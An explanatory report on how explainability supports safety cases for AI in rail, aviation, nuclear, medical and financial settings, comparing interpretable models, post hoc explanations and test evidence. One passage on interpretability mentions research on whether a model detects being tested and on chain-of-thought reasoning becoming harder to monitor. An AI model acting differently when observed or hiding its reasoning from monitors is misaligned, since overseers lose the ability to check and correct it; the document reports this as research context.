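The binding rail rules are general and do not specifically require anyone to explain a trained model. In the EU, Regulation 402/2013 sets a common method for assessing the risk of significant changes to the railway, and Great Britain has kept its own version. The organisation proposing a change identifies the hazards and shows that it has controlled them. An independent assessment body then reports on whether the process and results are sound. For signalling, the European standard EN 50129 also sets out what a safety case should contain.

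The common method offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Suppose a company wants to fit driverless trains with a camera system that detects people on the track. A code of practice normally has to be widely recognised in the railway sector, so ISO/PAS 8800 would not qualify automatically. A comparison with another detector is weak if the two were trained on different data. The company will probably have to estimate the risk explicitly, and the assessor can then ask what the detector relies on and when it fails.

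Applicants should ask the EU Agency for Railways, or the Office of Rail and Road in Britain, about any current guidance before they settle on their methods. They should also watch for any sector rules that follow from the AI Act.

### How an explanation supports a claim in a safety case

The argument in a safety case has to show why the evidence is complete enough, according to HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), an engineering study of low-speed automated vehicles. An explanation can enter that argument in five steps:

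1. State a claim narrow enough that a test could prove it wrong.
2. Set out what the model's behaviour should look like if the claim is true.
3. Produce the explanation, and check it against the model with a different method.
4. Search for cases that contradict the claim, and record the doubt that remains.
5. Reduce the doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim, or add protection that works even if the claim is false.

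Suppose the maker of the diversion assistant has retrained the model because the old one ignored hospitals. The explanation now reports that travel time to a suitable hospital is the main influence in medical emergencies. The safety case might include these four lines:

- **Claim:** In a medical emergency, the ranking depends strongly on the time needed to reach a suitable hospital.
- **Argument:** If so, a much longer journey to hospital should cost an airport first place when a good alternative is nearby.
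- **Evidence:** In 1,000 simulated emergencies with such an alternative, engineers added 30 minutes to the journey from the first-ranked airport, and it lost first place in 940.
- **Doubt:** Only 20 of the simulations involved small airports in winter, and the ranking failed to change in 9 of them.

The overall result is 94%, but only 55% in the winter cases. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that it is unsafe to rely on the claim in those conditions. The manufacturer could collect more winter records and retrain the model, or exclude those airports from the approval until it has done so. It could also have conventional software show the journey time to hospital beside every airport, which would help the crew even when the ranking is wrong.

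Performance tests have to support the claim that the assistant recommends the best airport. The evidence from the explanation does not establish it, because a model could give hospitals great weight and still misjudge the weather. The explanation does add a reason to expect results similar to those in the tests on flights that nobody tested. An unfaithful explanation is therefore very damaging in a safety case, because it extends confidence to untested conditions, where there are no results to correct it.

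### The sectors compared

| Sector | Binding text | What reviewers get | What end users get | Must someone test the explanation itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, UN | Regulation No. 185, if adopted in early 2027 | Safety case, safety management audit, test results | Requests to take over, where a person must be ready to drive | Only as part of the safety case |
| Driverless vehicles, EU | Regulation 2022/1426, as amended | Explanation of functions, inputs and safety concept | Warnings, a manual, camera views for remote operators | Partly: the authority checks that the vehicle matches its description |
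| Vehicles, Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with secondary rules to come | Evidence for the self-driving test | Largely left to the secondary rules | Not settled |
| Vehicles, US | Federal safety standards | No general pre-sale file | No federal duty to give reasons for driving decisions | No |
| Nuclear, UK | Site licence conditions | Safety case | Operating instructions and training | No separate duty, but ONR can ask if the safety case relies on it |
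| Nuclear, US | NRC regulations, under revision | Safety analysis and quality records | Control room displays, procedures and training | Simulator validation covers use of the display, not faithfulness |
| Rail, EU and Great Britain | Common safety method | Risk assessment and an independent assessor's report | Operating rules and training | No separate duty, but the assessor can ask if the risk assessment relies on it |

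## Where the needs of reviewers and end users differ

Reviewers need to know whether the system behaves acceptably over its whole operational design domain, while end users need to know whether to act on the output in front of them. Most of the other differences between their needs follow from this one. For example, applicants write safety cases for reviewers. A captain choosing between two airports will not read one, and would find little in it to help with the choice.

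| | Reviewer | End user |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system behave acceptably wherever the approval would let it operate? | Should I act on this output now? |
| Scope | Every condition in the operational design domain, including rare ones | One output, in tonight's conditions |
| Time available | Weeks or months, with the chance to ask for more | Seconds or minutes, often alongside other work |
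| Expertise | Safety assessment and some machine learning, but perhaps no experience of the job | The job itself, but usually little machine learning |
| Form | Reports, data and test results, with an argument that connects them | A few words, figures or marks beside the output |
| Consequence of error | A flaw enters service and can recur on every flight | The crew follows bad advice or rejects good advice |

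Reviewers have the strictest requirements for where an explanation comes from, but perhaps the least strict for how it is presented. Sheh and Monteath say this about compliance and forensic work, where the readers are heavily invested in understanding the system. These readers also need to know how the training data led to a mistake, because that may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

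Some end-user questions are about hypothetical situations rather than a single output. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* lists both "what would you do if ...?" and "why did you do that?" as questions end users may ask. Pilots have time to ask the first kind in training. General information about a system does not replace the reasons for an output, though. In *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report on a meeting in Singapore, Chen (2024) proposes telling users the basics of the data and the model, the risks, and how to give feedback. A captain could know all of that and still not know whether to choose B, and Chen treats the reasons behind single outcomes separately.

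### Why one document rarely serves both

In the safety case for the retrained diversion assistant, the ranking responded to a longer hospital journey in 940 of 1,000 simulated emergencies. The manufacturer might summarise this in the pilots' manual as "in a medical emergency, the ranking depends mainly on the time to hospital". That summary is adequate for the reviewer, because the safety case also contains the 60 exceptions and the weak winter results, and the authority can limit the approval accordingly. But for a captain whose flight resembles one of the 60, the summary would be wrong about the ranking on the screen, even though it is true of the model in general. Giving the captain the whole safety case would not help, since nobody can search it during a medical emergency.

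The cockpit display has the opposite weakness. A pilot can check "B first: longer runway; fuel close to reserve" in under a minute. A reviewer who collected 50 such displays would know the stated reasons for 50 rankings, but not whether those reasons are faithful to how the model produced the rankings, or how the model behaves at airports missing from the sample. The reviewer also has to assess the display itself, and so needs evidence about the explanation that the pilot doesn't need. This is why EASA's separate objectives for the two groups make sense.

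The software may also need different methods to answer reviewers and end users. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings near steel drums. Its operator sees it change course and asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B. The software can answer from its records that the sensors showed an obstacle on the way to B, and can add a picture for the operator to check. A nuclear inspector asks why the robot cannot go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum. To answer, the software tests the instruction internally, without moving the robot, and reports the rule that blocked it.

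That answer covers only one waypoint. For wider assurance, Luckcuck and colleagues suggest a tool that exhaustively checks the decision-making program against its rules. This is possible because explicit plans and logic govern the robot's main decisions. The diversion assistant ranks airports with a trained model, so its reviewer will mostly have to rely on evidence from samples.

### What studies of these needs have found

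People who already work with an AI tool can often say in detail what they want from it. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews of 90 to 120 minutes each with ten requirements engineers from regulated industries, including aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy. All had used AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams, and three had stopped using them. Nine of the ten complained that the outputs lacked transparency. The feature they considered most critical was an automatic link from each part of a diagram to the requirement behind it. They also wanted reasons for design choices and checks against safety standards.

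These engineers were end users of the tools, but they wanted much the same things as reviewers, probably because they had to defend the designs to auditors. One said that because the team could not explain the AI's diagrams, it did not show them to outside stakeholders. The interviews are therefore better evidence about applicants than about pilots or clinicians. It is also unclear from the interviews how much extra work came from missing explanations and how much came from errors. One engineer reported that a two-week design phase took nearly six weeks because of manual checking, but the tools' output also left out required functions and was wrong about how vehicle systems interact. Someone would have had to catch those mistakes even if the output had been well explained.

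Clinicians who were new to AI had much more difficulty. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. An earlier version was titled *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need*. Over 18 months, the researchers held eight interviews with the developers, observed ten of their meetings, and spent 73 hours with clinicians at a Norwegian hospital. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants.

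The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but got no useful answer, even with mock-ups. They then showed the clinicians only the predicted risk and waited for questions. For the first infant, the clinicians agreed with the figure and asked nothing. For the second, the predicted risk was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what in the video had led to that figure. The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip. In response, they built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could find the passages worth watching again.

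The eighth infant's case tested the graph because the clinicians disagreed with the model, which estimated the risk at 76% when they thought it was low. They watched the video again and carried out a further assessment. They still thought the risk was low, but decided to follow the child more closely.

The graph suited the clinicians but would give a reviewer very little information. It shows when the predicted risk rose, but not which movement raised it or how the model performs at other hospitals. Sporsem and colleagues also warn that clinicians may assume the model reasons as they do and give it too much weight. The developers were able to show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the effect on a decision still being made is unknown. The study examined trust and use, not whether the clinicians' assessments became more accurate.

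Researchers can also ask people to respond to scenarios, as Taylor, Jay and colleagues did in an interview study for the nuclear industry, *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (2022). According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the researchers asked 16 stakeholders what information they would want in various scenarios and compared the answers with the way people explain things. Luckcuck and colleagues treat the results as a starting point, and want developers to consult representative samples of every group that will depend on the explanations. They also warn that too much detail could delay an operator at a critical moment.

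In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to think aloud as they worked out explainability requirements for a real driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist. The participants gathered requirements through interviews, brainstorming or task analysis, then wrote them up and checked them.

The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. In the brainstorming, they drifted towards familiar properties such as performance and safety, and in the task analysis, they struggled to find where explanations belonged in the workflow. The resulting requirements were often too vague to test, so the final checks frequently focused on wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. Participants who compared the requirements with the law had trouble with abstract terms, and no legal expert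 was present. The results are preliminary and come from one company. All eight participants were engineers or researchers, so the study is evidence of how developers cope with the task, not of what truck drivers need.

### What small samples can and cannot show

An interview study needs only one credible case to establish that a need exists. Three clinicians are also enough to refute the idea that users can always state their needs in advance. A small sample will often include someone with a common need too. If one person in five has a need, the probability that a random sample of ten includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only one in 20 has it, the probability falls to 40%. In aviation, the rare need could be the important one, such as that of crews who fly to small mountain airports in winter.

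Small samples are much worse at showing how common a need is. Even if Shah and colleagues had chosen their engineers at random, a result of nine out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. They recruited through LinkedIn, so the real uncertainty is larger. They heard no new themes after six interviews, which suggests that interviewing more engineers of the same kind would have added little, but a manufacturer cannot use this to infer what pilots need.

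Needs can vary even within one job. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports interviews at two manufacturing plants, where operators mainly wanted short texts. Operators at one plant wanted them much more often than those at the other, who would probably ask only when production went wrong. An aircraft manufacturer that studied pilots at a single airline could easily misjudge what pilots elsewhere need. Finding out whether people make better decisions with the explanations they asked for requires an experiment, because interviews cannot show this.

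### Does the law neglect end users?

Hummel, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI*, argue that the AI Act puts duties on providers and deployers but has no technical requirements centred on users' needs. Their example is software that predicts how much longer intensive-care patients will stay, to help staff decide whom to move to another ward. The developers wanted performance and reliability, the hospital's managers wanted acceptance and legal compliance, and the clinicians wanted outputs they could interpret and question. The Act places duties on the developers and the hospital, and leaves it to them to meet the clinicians' needs. Hummel and colleagues concluded that the developer could assess the software's compliance itself. If so, no outside assessor would have to check before launch whether it met those needs.

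The usual reply is that Article 14 of the EU AI Act already covers end users, because a provider can hardly make human oversight work without considering the people who do it. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Human factors rules for cockpits, medical devices and nuclear control rooms also apply.

The criticism is right about method, though it goes too far if it means that the law ignores end users. The Act allows a provider to write its Article 14 measures without observing a clinician at work, and it sets no level of understanding that users must reach. Human factors rules probably fill much of this gap in cockpits and control rooms, where testing with crews is established practice. For software on a hospital ward, a reviewer would do well to ask which users the provider observed and what it changed as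 a result.

### How to find out what end users need

Asking users what they need is not enough, especially when the system is new to them. Experts often cannot put their judgement into words, and one of the Norwegian clinicians described theirs as a "gut feeling". People may also give the answer that sounds responsible. Most pilots would probably say they want to see the assistant's reasons, but that does not show which reasons they would use with a sick passenger on board.

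Some evidence supports asking people directly. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) compared interviews, focus groups and a survey at a German IT consultancy and found interviews the most efficient. But it did not test observation, and it concerned personnel software, which is easier to imagine using than a new diagnostic model. Written material can also help. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) reports a study in which 13 participants worked from written descriptions of how people use a system. The number and type of explanation needs differed considerably between systems, so a manufacturer can start from written descriptions but should not copy the results from another product.

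For the diversion assistant, the manufacturer could proceed as follows:

1. Analyse the task. Watch crews handle diversions in a simulator without the assistant, and record what they look up, in what order, and whom they call. In group interviews by Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, seven intensive-care clinicians described decisions that rest on a wide range of factors. Crews may likewise use information that the model never receives, and the display should make that clear.
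2. Mark the decision points, where an explanation could change what the crew does. These include accepting or questioning the ranking, committing to an airport, and changing the plan when the weather worsens. For each one, note what the crew must know, how long they have, and which mistake would be worst.
3. Put mock-ups into the task. Begin with the ranking and very little explanation, and write down every question the crew asks unprompted. The Norwegian clinicians could not say much about mock-ups in the abstract but asked precise questions about real patients, so a simulator session is likely to reveal more than a meeting.
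4. Walk through scenarios in which the crew and the assistant disagree, including some where the assistant is wrong. Vary the time pressure, and recruit crews from several airlines.
5. Write acceptance criteria that name the user, the situation, the information and a measurable result.

An acceptance criterion must be something a system can fail in a test, which rules out "The system shall give pilots transparent explanations." A usable criterion might be: "When landing at the first-ranked airport would leave less than ten minutes of fuel above the reserve, at least 19 of 20 crews notice this within 30 seconds, without opening another page." Designers then know to show the fuel margin beside the ranking, and the reviewer has a result to check. However, 19 successes in 20 are consistent with as many as one crew in four missing the problem in service. The authority could therefore ask for trials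 with more crews, or for a separate fuel warning that does not depend on the crew reading the explanation.

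## Choosing between a readable model, an added explanation and test evidence alone

Once a manufacturer knows what its reviewers and pilots need to understand, it has three broad options. It can build an interpretable model, whose calculation people can follow directly. It can build an opaque model, such as a large neural network, and add software that computes post hoc explanations. Or it can build an opaque model and rely on performance tests alone, without explaining the model's reasoning.

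An interpretable model gives the reviewer and the pilot the same account of a ranking, which is faithful because it is the calculation itself. Added explanations let developers use the most accurate model and still show people something about it. Relying on tests alone avoids the risk of a false explanation, and tests measure whether the assistant picks good airports, which is what passengers care about most. Any of these systems would need performance tests, so the choice is what, if anything, to add to them. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophy paper on medical AI, compares the same options and favours interpretable models.

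### The case for an interpretable model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for interpretable models. An explanation that matched an opaque model completely could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader usually can't tell which cases those are.

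Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can be unfaithful. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate model could reproduce most of the predictions from race, which the original model never used.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved the predictions significantly by correcting the data, which was easier because they could read the models.

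COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. More inputs also create more chances for clerical mistakes. If staff make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

An algorithm found the three rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of:

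share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. When λ is 0.01, the algorithm keeps a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be very slow, but this one took under a minute.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data like the diversion assistant's inputs, such as runway length, fuel and flying time, and weaker for scans, camera images and free text. *Position* (2026), a paper on research priorities, prefers interpretable models where they are feasible but points out that nobody knows how to build many modern models, including large language models, in an interpretable form. For those models, post hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that this takes more expertise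 and computation.

Rudin suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Reviewers can ask for this comparison without waiting for a new rule. Suppose the assistant's neural network picks an acceptable airport in 970 of 1,000 simulated diversions, and a simple points system does so in 962. The gap may well be due to chance, so the manufacturer should probably use the points system. If the points system did so in only 880, there would be a safety reason to accept the opaque model.

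### The case for relying on test evidence

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanation methods offer false hope in healthcare, which should rely on rigorous validation instead. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise and respond to their argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but argue that users often cannot judge whether an explanation for a single patient makes sense, so they rely on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same pixels. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

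Ghassemi also co-wrote *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) with Afroogh, Ahmed and many others. It proposes that experts check AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that perform well. The paper compares this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, the philosopher Alex John London similarly argues that doctors often cannot say why a treatment works, and that proven accuracy matters more than an explanation.

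People who write about medical ethics disagree about whether AI systems must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 papers on decision-support systems. Of these, 17 treated explainability as a requirement and 27 did not, although some of the 27 took that position only for certain contexts.

Afroogh and colleagues also see a dilemma in explaining complex models. An account that captures the whole calculation is too complicated for most users, while one they can follow leaves out too much to be accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a good reply, that the ideal gas law also simplifies but still helps people understand how real gases behave. But engineers know roughly when the gas law stops working, such as at very high pressure. An explanation of the assistant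 would need similarly well-understood limits, which the manufacturer would have to find by testing.

Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but explains nothing, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate over the tool. But if these rates held in practice, choosing the doctor would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, which is a lot to accept in exchange for an explanation. It is hard to know, though, whether the 2% would hold in the hospital that buys the tool.

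### What tests leave uncovered

Cinà and colleagues warn that a model may become less reliable when its input data change, and that it may have learned associations that hold only in the training data. Rudin describes a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the type of machine, not the patient. This shortcut could have raised the network's scores in tests on images from the same hospitals.

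More testing helps only if it covers the right conditions. If the assistant made no serious error in 1,000 randomly chosen simulations, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 0.3% in conditions like those it simulated. If none of the simulations involved a snowbound mountain airport, the manufacturer could not tell from the result how the assistant ranks one.

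An explanation can suggest what to test next. If it shows that the ranking depends heavily on runway length, engineers know to test airports with a short runway and an excellent hospital. Rudin opposes added explanations for high-stakes decisions, but writes that even an explained black box would have exposed the "portable" problem.

Defenders of test evidence can reply that an explanation may fail in exactly the conditions that nobody tested. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanation models tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundaries, where a small change in the input alters the output. For the assistant, this happens when the choice between two airports is close, which is also when a pilot is most likely to want a reason.

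This is a strong reason not to accept an explanation in place of tests, but only a weak reason not to use one when planning tests. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy, and suggest that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before an expensive clinical trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail, and a cockpit assistant is more like these machines than like a drug.

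For a safety-critical system, the best approach is to base approval on tests and use explanations to find conditions the tests have missed. If the manufacturer cannot build an adequate interpretable model or produce a faithful explanation, the reviewer can still limit where and how the system operates.

### How financial supervisors face the same choice

Banks and insurers already use opaque models for decisions that supervisors have to check. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, discusses what supervisors could do when such a model outperforms simpler ones but nobody can fully explain it. The paper gives its authors' own views and is not binding.

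Few existing guidelines on managing model risk mention explainability, although many imply it by requiring firms to understand and challenge their models. The guidelines also demand more of riskier models, and opacity adds to a model's risk, so the least explainable models face the strictest demands for explanation. These demands are harder to meet when a firm buys its model from a third party. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model as unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it, whereas US guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

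Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in various scenarios, much like Rudin's weaker proposal. Supervisors could waive part of the explainability standard only if the complex model performed clearly and significantly better and the gap in explanation was limited. In return, the firm would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme situations.

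Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would consider tighter limits on the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow these models only for certain types of risk, or set a stricter **output floor**, which limits how far a model can reduce the capital requirement. For example, if the standard method gives a requirement of €100 million and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least €80 million, even when its model calculates €60 million. The paper also reports options from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, including using a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one.

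Several of these ideas would work for the diversion assistant. The authority could approve it only for regions with plenty of training records, or let it comment on a conventional ranking instead of producing its own. Conventional software that enforces the fuel reserve would act much like an output floor. But a waiver should be harder to get in aviation than in banking, because a bank can hold extra capital to absorb a model's mistakes, while an aircraft has much less room for error.

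### Feature attribution and the Shapley calculation

If the manufacturer adds an explanation, it has to choose a form. One form, feature attribution, scores each input by its contribution to the output. LIME, a common attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simpler model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The simpler model's weights show which inputs mattered most around that case.

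Another method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Suppose a simplified assistant scores airport B using only the weather and the fuel on landing:

| What the model knows | Score for airport B |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| Weather only | 55 |
| Fuel only | 50 |
| Both | 80 |

The two factors together raise the score by 40 points. To divide this rise, the method reveals the factors in each possible order and averages what each one adds:

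| Order | Weather adds | Fuel adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weather first | 55 − 40 = 15 | 80 − 55 = 25 |
| Fuel first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 22.5 | 17.5 |

Weather alone would have added 15 points and fuel alone 10, but together they add 40. The other 15 points appear only when the model has both inputs, perhaps because good weather makes a holding pattern unlikely and so makes the fuel margin more valuable. The Shapley method splits those 15 points equally, which gives weather 22.5 points and fuel 17.5.

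A real model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the resulting scores. The choice of those cases therefore affects the answer. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from four with two factors to more than a million with 20, so the software usually has to estimate each factor's contribution from a sample of combinations or use a shortcut that suits the type of model.

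The attributions are most useful to a reviewer in bulk. The manufacturer could compute them for thousands of simulated diversions and report the average size of each factor's contribution, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. If, in medical emergencies, the presence of an airline maintenance base contributed more than the time to hospital, the reviewer would have reason to investigate. The manufacturer should also break the results down by season and type of airport.

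A single attribution can mislead a pilot. Suppose airport A scores 55 and airport B scores 80, and the crew learns that the weather report for B is unusable. Subtracting the 22.5 points attributed to weather leaves B with 57.5, so B still appears to be ahead. But the model scores B at 50 when it uses fuel alone, which puts A first. The 22.5 is an average over the two orders in which weather and fuel can be added, so it does not predict how B's score changes when the crew loses the weather report.

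### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A **counterfactual** explanation gives the smallest change in the input that would change the output. The software searches for it by altering the inputs and rerunning the model. For the pilots, it might be "A would rank above B if fuel on landing at B were 300 kg lower". This is often more useful than an attribution, because the crew can compare the 300 kg with the uncertainty in the fuel estimate and track that estimate during the flight.

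Counterfactuals also suit the people a decision affects. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling a mortgage applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement by changing the input and rerunning the model.

One output may have many counterfactuals, however, and the software has to select the smallest. Comparing 300 kg of fuel with 10 knots of wind requires judging how much each matters, and Rudin notes that the smallest change may differ from person to person. The developers should also rule out impossible changes, such as moving the airport closer.

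**Similar past cases** suit people who reason from experience. The software measures how similar the current case is to each past one, then displays the nearest ones and how they turned out. The assistant might show three earlier medical diversions in the same region, including one in which the crew had to wait for an ambulance. If even the nearest case is very different, that is a useful warning.

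These cases explain the output only if the model used them to produce it. Rudin counts case-based reasoning among interpretable models because such a model bases its prediction on the cases it shows. If separate software picks the cases after a neural network has produced the ranking, it may measure similarity differently from the network. The display should then present the cases as background for the crew, not as reasons for the ranking.

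### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a form of feature attribution for images. One method measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the most influential areas. Rudin objects that the map shows which part of the image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In one example, a photograph's map for the label "husky" looks almost the same as its map for "flute".

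Reviewers should therefore ask for saliency maps for wrong answers as well as right ones. Maps from thousands of scans could reveal that stroke software often responds to a label in the corner of the image. Engineers could then remove the label and see whether the scores change. A radiologist can reasonably use a map to decide where to look first, but not to confirm that the result is correct. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that researchers who tested saliency maps found them too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions.

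The choice depends partly on the type of data. Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel means nothing, whereas a blood glucose level in a patient's record has a clear meaning that a doctor can assess. Runway length and fuel have a similarly clear meaning to a pilot.

### Confidence and out-of-domain warnings

EASA's objectives call for confidence figures and for warnings about unfamiliar conditions. Developers can estimate confidence by training several versions of the model and measuring how much they disagree, then checking the figure against test results. They can detect unfamiliar conditions by measuring how far the current inputs are from the training data.

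The assistant needs both a confidence figure and a separate warning for conditions outside its limits. The crew should see the warning even if the confidence figure is high, because a model can be confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, which found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar patient records.

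### Written rationales from language models

A language model can write a rationale as it writes anything else, by predicting one piece of text after another. The rationale may come after the answer or before it, as a "chain of thought". Either way, it may be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced the answer. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, the output depends partly on random draws, so the same question can produce a different answer and a different rationale.

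Developers can instead examine a language model from outside. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) changes the wording of a prompt, measures how much each change alters the output, and fits a simple model that gives every word a weight. Like LIME, this requires many extra runs, so it suits a reviewer better than a pilot waiting for an answer. It can show that a word such as "chest" affected the output, but not how the model processed it.

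A written rationale is still useful if it links to sources the user can check, such as the guideline behind a recommended drug dose. Checking them tests the advice but not the model's reasoning, and the manufacturer should label the rationale to say so.

### What interpretability research offers a reviewer today

**Mechanistic interpretability** researchers try to explain neural networks by studying their internal parts. The field's original aim was a full account of how a network works. Such an account would be extremely valuable to a reviewer, but none exists for the large language models now in use. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of one leading team, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

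Two leading teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems where it can measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested. In that work, a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

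Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models for unwanted behaviour and finding its causes. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

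Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps between one prompt and a model's response. An investigator could already use such a graph to form a theory about why a system failed, then test the theory by changing the input. Such methods need access to the model's internal activity, so a device maker that rents a language model over the internet generally cannot use them. The maker would need the model's developer to do the analysis or provide access.

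None of this supports a general claim that a large model is now understood. If an applicant cites interpretability research, the reviewer should ask which specific behaviour of the applicant's model it explains and what test could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

### Matching the form to the need

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation partly by its target group, context and goal, and the table matches forms of explanation to needs on that basis. The table is meant for use after the manufacturer has considered an interpretable model, which could meet several of these needs at once.

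| Who needs what | Form that fits best | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wants to know what the model relies on | Feature attributions over many cases, broken down by condition | Averages can hide rare conditions |
| An engineer suspects that an image model uses a shortcut | Saliency maps over many images, then tests with the suspected feature removed | A map shows where, not how |
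| A pilot wants to know what would change the ranking | Counterfactual with a clear threshold | The change must be possible in flight |
| A clinician wants to compare a patient with earlier ones | Similar past cases and their outcomes | The model may not have used those cases |
| Any end user wants to know how carefully to check an output | Tested confidence figure and a separate out-of-domain warning | Neither gives a reason for the output |
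| A user wants to check a language model's advice | Links to sources that the user can read | The sources may not be what produced the advice |
| An affected person wants to know why they got a result | Counterfactual in plain words, with the reasons of whoever made the decision | The smallest change may not be one the person can make |
| An investigator wants to know what caused a failure | Recorded inputs, rerun with changes on the same version of the model | A different version may behave differently |
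| A crew has only seconds to act | The critical margin and any warning, with reasons available later | Missing details must not hide a danger |

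## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

Whatever form of explanation a manufacturer chooses, someone has to check that it is faithful. EASA has not set a method for this, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty as a paradox, because grading an explanation exactly requires knowing how the model behaves, and people want explanations because they don't know that.

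The available tests compare the explanation with something easier to observe, such as how the output responds to a changed input. They generally detect false explanations better than they confirm true ones, so an applicant will usually need more than one test.

### Randomising the model's weights

If an explanation depends on what the model has learned, it should change when engineers destroy that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed saliency maps for trained image networks, replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, and computed the maps again. In a second test, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

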